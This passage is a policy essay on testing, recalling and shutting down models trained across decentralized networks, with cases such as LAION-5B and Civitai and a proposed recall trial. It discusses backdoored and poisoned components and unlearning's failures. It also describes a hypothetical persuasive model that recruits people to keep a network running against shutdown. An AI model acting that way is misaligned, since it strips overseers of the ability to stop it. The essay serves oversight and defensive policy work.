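A training network could fund testing through a levy on its own payments. Covenant-72B took about 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes each, or roughly three months, with an average of about 195 processors active at a time. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each, the processors would have cost about $1.7 million. A 1 per cent levy would have raised about $17,000, enough to cover the computing for many tests but very little specialist time. A 5 per cent levy would have raised about $85,000, perhaps enough for one serious study in one field. Participants would object to the cost, and a competing network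 without the levy could pay them more.

Government institutes have the specialists to test these models and don't depend on the network for money. But they have limited staff and sensibly start with the most capable models, so they would probably test a jointly trained model only once it was nearly as capable as the leading ones. For smaller models, the fairest arrangement may be for the coordinator to pay for testing and someone else to choose the tester, since the coordinator could choose a lenient one.

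A bad test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Both coordinators could have stopped their runs, but a Covenant-72B participant who discovered a dangerous ability in its own copy had no stated duty to tell anyone, and might have seen the discovery as a reason to keep the copy. EU law wouldn't have required either company to run these tests on models this small.

Testers also have to decide whom to tell about a dangerous model. Criminals can learn from a public warning which model to download. Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to its maker first, and a tester could do the same with Covenant AI or Pluralis. If the coordinator is pseudonymous and doesn't answer, the tester would have to approach the hosts and larger deployers one by one. The organisers could avoid some of these difficulties by stating before a run begins which test results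 would stop it, who will receive them and who has the authority to act.

### Two studies that would help

Researchers could easily check the claim that anyone can test an open model. They could list all the open-weight models above a certain size released in one year, including those trained jointly by strangers, and count how many were independently tested for dangerous abilities within 30 days. They should count only tests in which the testers first retrained the model not to refuse. If most of the models were tested this way, openness would be leading to the scrutiny its supporters expect. If only models from well-known companies were, jointly trained models would need dedicated funding for testing.

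A second study could measure how much testers miss when they see only parts. A laboratory would build 40 assistants, each from a base model, an adapter and a tool. It would give 20 of them a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, such as breaking an invented cipher. In some of those 20, the ability would appear only when all three parts were together. Separate teams would receive the base models, the adapters, the combined models without tools, or the complete assistants.

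If the teams with combined models found nearly all the planted abilities, one good test before release would be enough for most purposes, and the coordinator or fine-tuner could run it. If only the teams with complete assistants found them, deployers would have to test too, including small companies like the shipping firm that have only ever tested models for accuracy.

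## Whether a dangerous model or component can be recalled

When a tester finds a backdoor or a dangerous ability, somebody has to remove the faulty model or component everywhere it is used. Carmakers can recall a faulty brake because they know which cars contain it and who bought them. Few people in an AI supply chain keep records like these, and the missing information is harder to recover when suppliers are anonymous.

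### Six steps

Suppose a customer tells the shipping company that its contract assistant named the wrong party as liable for a delay. The company doesn't yet know which component caused the error, but it can detach the adapter and ask the same question again. If the answer is now correct, the adapter probably caused the error, and the company can leave it off. Other buyers of the adapter still have the fault, so somebody has to trace and warn them, get them to stop using the adapter, and repair or replace it.

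| Step | Who could do it if the supplier is anonymous | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the fault | Deployers, their customers, outside testers | The questions and answers that revealed it |
| Identify the faulty part | The deployer or fine-tuner | A list of components with exact versions |
| Trace every model that used it | The marketplace or model-sharing site; researchers who compare weights | Sales and download records, declared parent models, samples of the weights |
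| Notify users | The marketplace or site | A working contact for each user |
| Stop use | Each deployer and host; the coordinator, if the model needs its machines | A list of where the model is running |
| Repair or replace | Anyone with the training data and earlier copies of the weights; another supplier | The data, the training settings and the earlier copies |

The seller would normally have a list of customers to warn, but a seller who planted the backdoor won't use it. A marketplace that took the payments can warn buyers nearly as well if they gave it a working email address. If it knows them only by their blockchain addresses, it can post a warning but can't tell who has read it. A site that offers free downloads may know only how many times the file was downloaded.

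An honest seller can issue a recall notice without giving a name, by signing it with the same key that signed the adapter. Buyers can then check that the notice is genuine. Their software could look for notices whenever it loads a component, much as web browsers check for withdrawn security certificates. Marketplaces and trusted testers would need to issue notices too, since a dishonest seller would not.

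### Finding the derived models

Public warnings alone don't remove faulty models from use. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because opening the file could run hidden code. They found 5,040 public code repositories and 1,239 online applications that referenced these models, and 419 models fine-tuned from them. None of the common patterns in the code checked where the model came from. One flagged text classifier appeared in 449 repositories, and only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from it had moved to a safer file format.

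Some of these references matter little. The most frequently referenced model is a test file developers use to check their software. A dangerous file format is easier to fix than a backdoor in the weights, because the owner can convert the file to a safer format.

The figure of 419 is probably too low, since it depends on people declaring which model they started from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare no parent, though some of those have none to declare. The paper presents a tool that looks for the parent in the model's weights instead. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays measurably close to its base. The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and compares the sample with 37 known base models. In a test on real models, it identified the right parent for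 all 13 derived models and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model.

Comparing a model's weights against a database of known models would help to recall a faulty base model. It would help to recall an anonymous seller's adapter only if somebody had first added that adapter to the database. Comparing weights can't reveal that one model was trained on another's answers, and people who want to hide a model's origin can alter its weights to defeat the comparison.

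It is safest to assume that models derived from a faulty model share its fault. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts designed for a base model work better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts designed for unrelated models do.

### The recall of LAION-5B

The best-documented recall of an AI component concerns LAION-5B, a free index of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. The German non-profit LAION published the index, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the index with databases of known child sexual abuse images and found many hundreds of matches. Thiel counted 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely images of such abuse, or 0.000017 per cent of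 the dataset.

LAION announced the dataset's withdrawal on 19 December 2023, the day it took effect (LAION 2023) and one day before the report's publication date in Stanford's repository. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before the report came out, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers had reported the image addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, which could get the images taken off the web. Taking them down would prevent new downloads but would not remove copies already on private computers.

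LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations gave LAION about 16 million digital fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with fingerprints of its own images, which it had calculated in early 2023 to guard against data poisoning. It could therefore remove 2,236 suspect links without anyone opening them. Many of those links were probably dead already. Without the old fingerprints, LAION would have had to download billions of images again, and some would have changed or disappeared.

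LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters flagged as risky. This made it safer to help people clean old copies by deleting whatever is missing from the new index, because comparing the two doesn't reveal which few of the removed entries are illegal. But anyone had been free to download the original, so LAION could only urge holders to clean or delete their copies.

Models already trained on the dataset were harder to withdraw. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes the Stanford report's advice that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Stable Diffusion 1.5 nevertheless stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, more than eight months after the dataset came down. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers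 say* reports that the company Runway removed it a few days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained models and did not describe it as a safety recall.

After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion v1.5, other people re-uploaded it. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, describes one copy as a mirror of Runway's withdrawn page, and *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, calls another an archival re-upload. Users also told each other about the withdrawal. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told anyone still using Runway's model to switch to another, but didn't mention the training data.

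Recalling LAION-5B was easier than most recalls involving anonymous suppliers would be. Its maker was publicly known, acted within a day and held useful records, and experts had already catalogued the faulty material. The cleaned dataset still took eight months to produce, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available afterwards.

### Open weights and hosted models

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which takes just over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. Hu and Rong point out that altered versions appear within days of a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the developer of an open model can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers at least watch for misuse of similar models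 they host themselves and monitor the altered versions people publish.

Hosts can still delist a model, which makes it harder to find. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model". Users also built a website where people could look up a deleted model by its name, old link or digital fingerprint.

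About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on that site, and others may have survived elsewhere. Hugging Face could have used the same fingerprints to block exact copies, although changing a single weight gives a file a new fingerprint. Civitai had also warned uploaders shortly before deleting the models, and archivists used that time to save them. A site that needs to recall a dangerous model would do better to remove it first and explain afterwards, even though honest users would lose access without warning.

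A host can switch off a model on its own machines, or give every customer a repaired version, within minutes. But if the weights are public, another host can start the old version. Kryś and colleagues think intervention is still possible through the specialised processors needed to serve many users, because most people can't afford their own. An order to a few dozen cloud companies could therefore end most large-scale use of a recalled model.

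The order would not stop someone who runs the model for a small group on a few processors. The need for hardware therefore does more to limit how many people can use a recalled model than to prevent anyone from running it. A criminal who wants help with one attack needs far less hardware than a business with a million customers.

Keeping the weights private makes a recall more likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it. Ordinary training leaves copies on many processors and in many saved checkpoints, and a developer who wants to keep one can do so more easily than an outsider can steal one. Barnett therefore considers proving that every copy is gone an unsolved problem. In Covenant-72B, every participant held a full copy of the weights long before the release.

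### The No-Off Problem

No single host can switch off a model split across a network, a difficulty Long calls the No-Off Problem. A small number of people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but a model on a network keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold all its parts. Stopping it requires nearly all the hosts to withdraw within a short time.

Suppose a network has seven stages with 16 machines each, and each machine leaves with probability q. The model survives if every stage keeps at least one machine:

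chance of survival = (1 − q¹⁶)⁷

If four-fifths of the machines leave at random, the model has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving, and if nine-tenths leave, about a 24 per cent chance. Software that moved the remaining machines to empty stages would raise both figures, because seven machines are in principle enough to run the model, though much more slowly.

Money makes it harder for participants to agree to abandon a model. In Long's design, they earn more from a model that performs better, so they would lose the most income by abandoning a very capable one. Newcomers would also have to turn down the chance to replace those who left. If the network divided customers' payments among the machines still serving them, each departure would increase the reward for staying.

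Long's greatest worry is a model that can influence people, either because attempts to make it safe have failed or because its trainers designed it that way. Such a model could persuade people to add computers to the network faster than others remove them. Long stresses that the model wouldn't need to be self-aware to do this.

Better methods of verifying computation could also make a dangerous run harder to stop from outside, unless the network has some other way to stop it. Long argues that if a network's checks are imperfect, outsiders who are willing to spend heavily keep some ability to halt the run in an emergency. Nearly perfect, cheap checks would protect the run from saboteurs but would also remove that ability, and the only option left might be physical, such as cutting communications.

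One possible remedy is to make stopping the default. Permission to run would expire, like the short-lived credentials that Pluralis issued, unless a varied group of keyholders approved each further week. People who wanted to keep a profitable model running would then have to win agreement, whereas in Long's scenario the people who want to stop it must do so. But the keyholders would have great power, and participants who together held all the weights and the necessary software could start a version without the rule.

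No large network has yet reached the condition Long describes. Pluralis-8B depended on its company for the first and last stages. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network could remove even the control that specialised hardware now provides.

### Removing what a model has learned

If a model can't be withdrawn, its owner may try to repair it. The surest repair is to retrain the model without the faulty material, but this is expensive. If investigators knew that a fault had entered Covenant-72B in the last fifth of its training, restarting from a copy saved just before that stage would cost about $340,000, compared with the $1.7 million estimated earlier for the whole run.

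Researchers hope to avoid that expense with unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain material. Unlearned models can score well on standard tests but still reveal the material when someone tries to extract it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a model with three billion weights on facts about 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. Several of the methods scored above 0.91 on a standard measure, where 1 means the model behaves like one that never learned the facts. When another model wrote and rewrote prompts to draw the facts out, 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of the answers leaked them, compared with 87.5 per cent without unlearning.

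A third AI model judged what counted as a leak, and people agreed with it in only seven of the ten cases they checked, so these percentages are rough. The small difference between the models with and without unlearning is still discouraging.

Newer unlearning methods do better against ordinary questions, but further training can bring back some of the deleted knowledge. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining ability in one test, against 0.83 for the next best, but did worse after a single round of training on the deleted material. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted this kind of relearning better than several older ones, but not as well as a model retrained without the material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) added a technique that reduced how much hazardous knowledge about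 biology and cyberattacks came back, but some still did.

Exact deletion, a stricter approach, aims to produce the same weights the model would have had without the material. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) tested it on models with up to 2.8 billion weights; Covenant-72B is about 26 times larger. Any exact method requires a precise record of what happened in training, and an anonymous participant who added poisoned text would not have recorded it honestly.

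Unlearning therefore can't yet replace retraining for a model that attackers can question repeatedly or train further. It may be good enough for a hosted model whose owner wants to stop accidental leaks and can block suspicious users. The dummy-backdoor method, however, can weaken backdoors if the defender guesses the attacker's aim.

### Orders to withdraw

Liability compensates victims but doesn't take a model out of use, so authorities also need the power to order its withdrawal. In Europe, the Commission can have general-purpose models withdrawn or recalled under the EU AI Act, and national authorities can order companies to correct or withdraw AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. National authorities could act against the heating controller that overheats flats, but probably not against a contract assistant that costs businesses money.

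Data protection law can apply to a dataset. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION wrote in December 2023 that the abuse images were data requiring immediate deletion under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 19 also requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A publisher that let strangers download its files could often rely on that exception.

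The United States has no general power to recall AI models, but the Federal Trade Commission has used settlements to make companies delete some. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models that the company had built with users' photographs. Unlike LAION's withdrawal, the settlement covered trained models as well as data, but it applied to a known company that could find its own models.

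All these powers require someone the authorities can identify. If the provider is anonymous, the authorities must turn to hosting companies. The EU's Digital Services Act sets out how these companies must respond to national orders against illegal content, but another law must first make the model illegal. As with Tornado Cash, pressure on intermediaries could greatly reduce the model's use while its files survived.

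### A trial recall

A laboratory could measure how well recall works by planting a harmless fault in a component and then recalling that component. It would recruit 200 small companies and developers who agreed to build test products from components on open marketplaces. Some would use an adapter that occasionally inserted the name of an invented port. They could merge the adapter, fine-tune it further or pass it on. Half the participants would keep component lists and use software that checked for signed recall notices. The others would work as usual.

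After six months, the laboratory would announce the recall without warning. It would record how many users received the notice and how many products still produced the invented name after 7, 30 and 90 days. It would also count the derived models that the tracing teams found and the models they wrongly identified as derived. With 100 products in each group, the laboratory could usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points between groups. Repair teams would work on some of the affected models, and attackers would then try to bring the fault back.

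Volunteers would probably cooperate better than real users, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one. If fewer than half the products with full records were clean after 30 days, regulators could not rely on recall for open components and would have to focus on testing before release. If nearly all were clean, and far fewer in the other group, the case for requiring component lists and recall notices would be strong.

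The No-Off Problem needs a separate trial on a small, harmless model split across a network of paid strangers. The organisers would ask everyone to stop running the model while customers' payments continued, then raise the payments and ask again. They would repeat the trial with a rule that permission to run the model expired every week. If most participants kept serving the model when they were free to refuse the request, but the network reliably stopped when permission expired, builders of larger networks would have good reason to include an expiry rule before training began.
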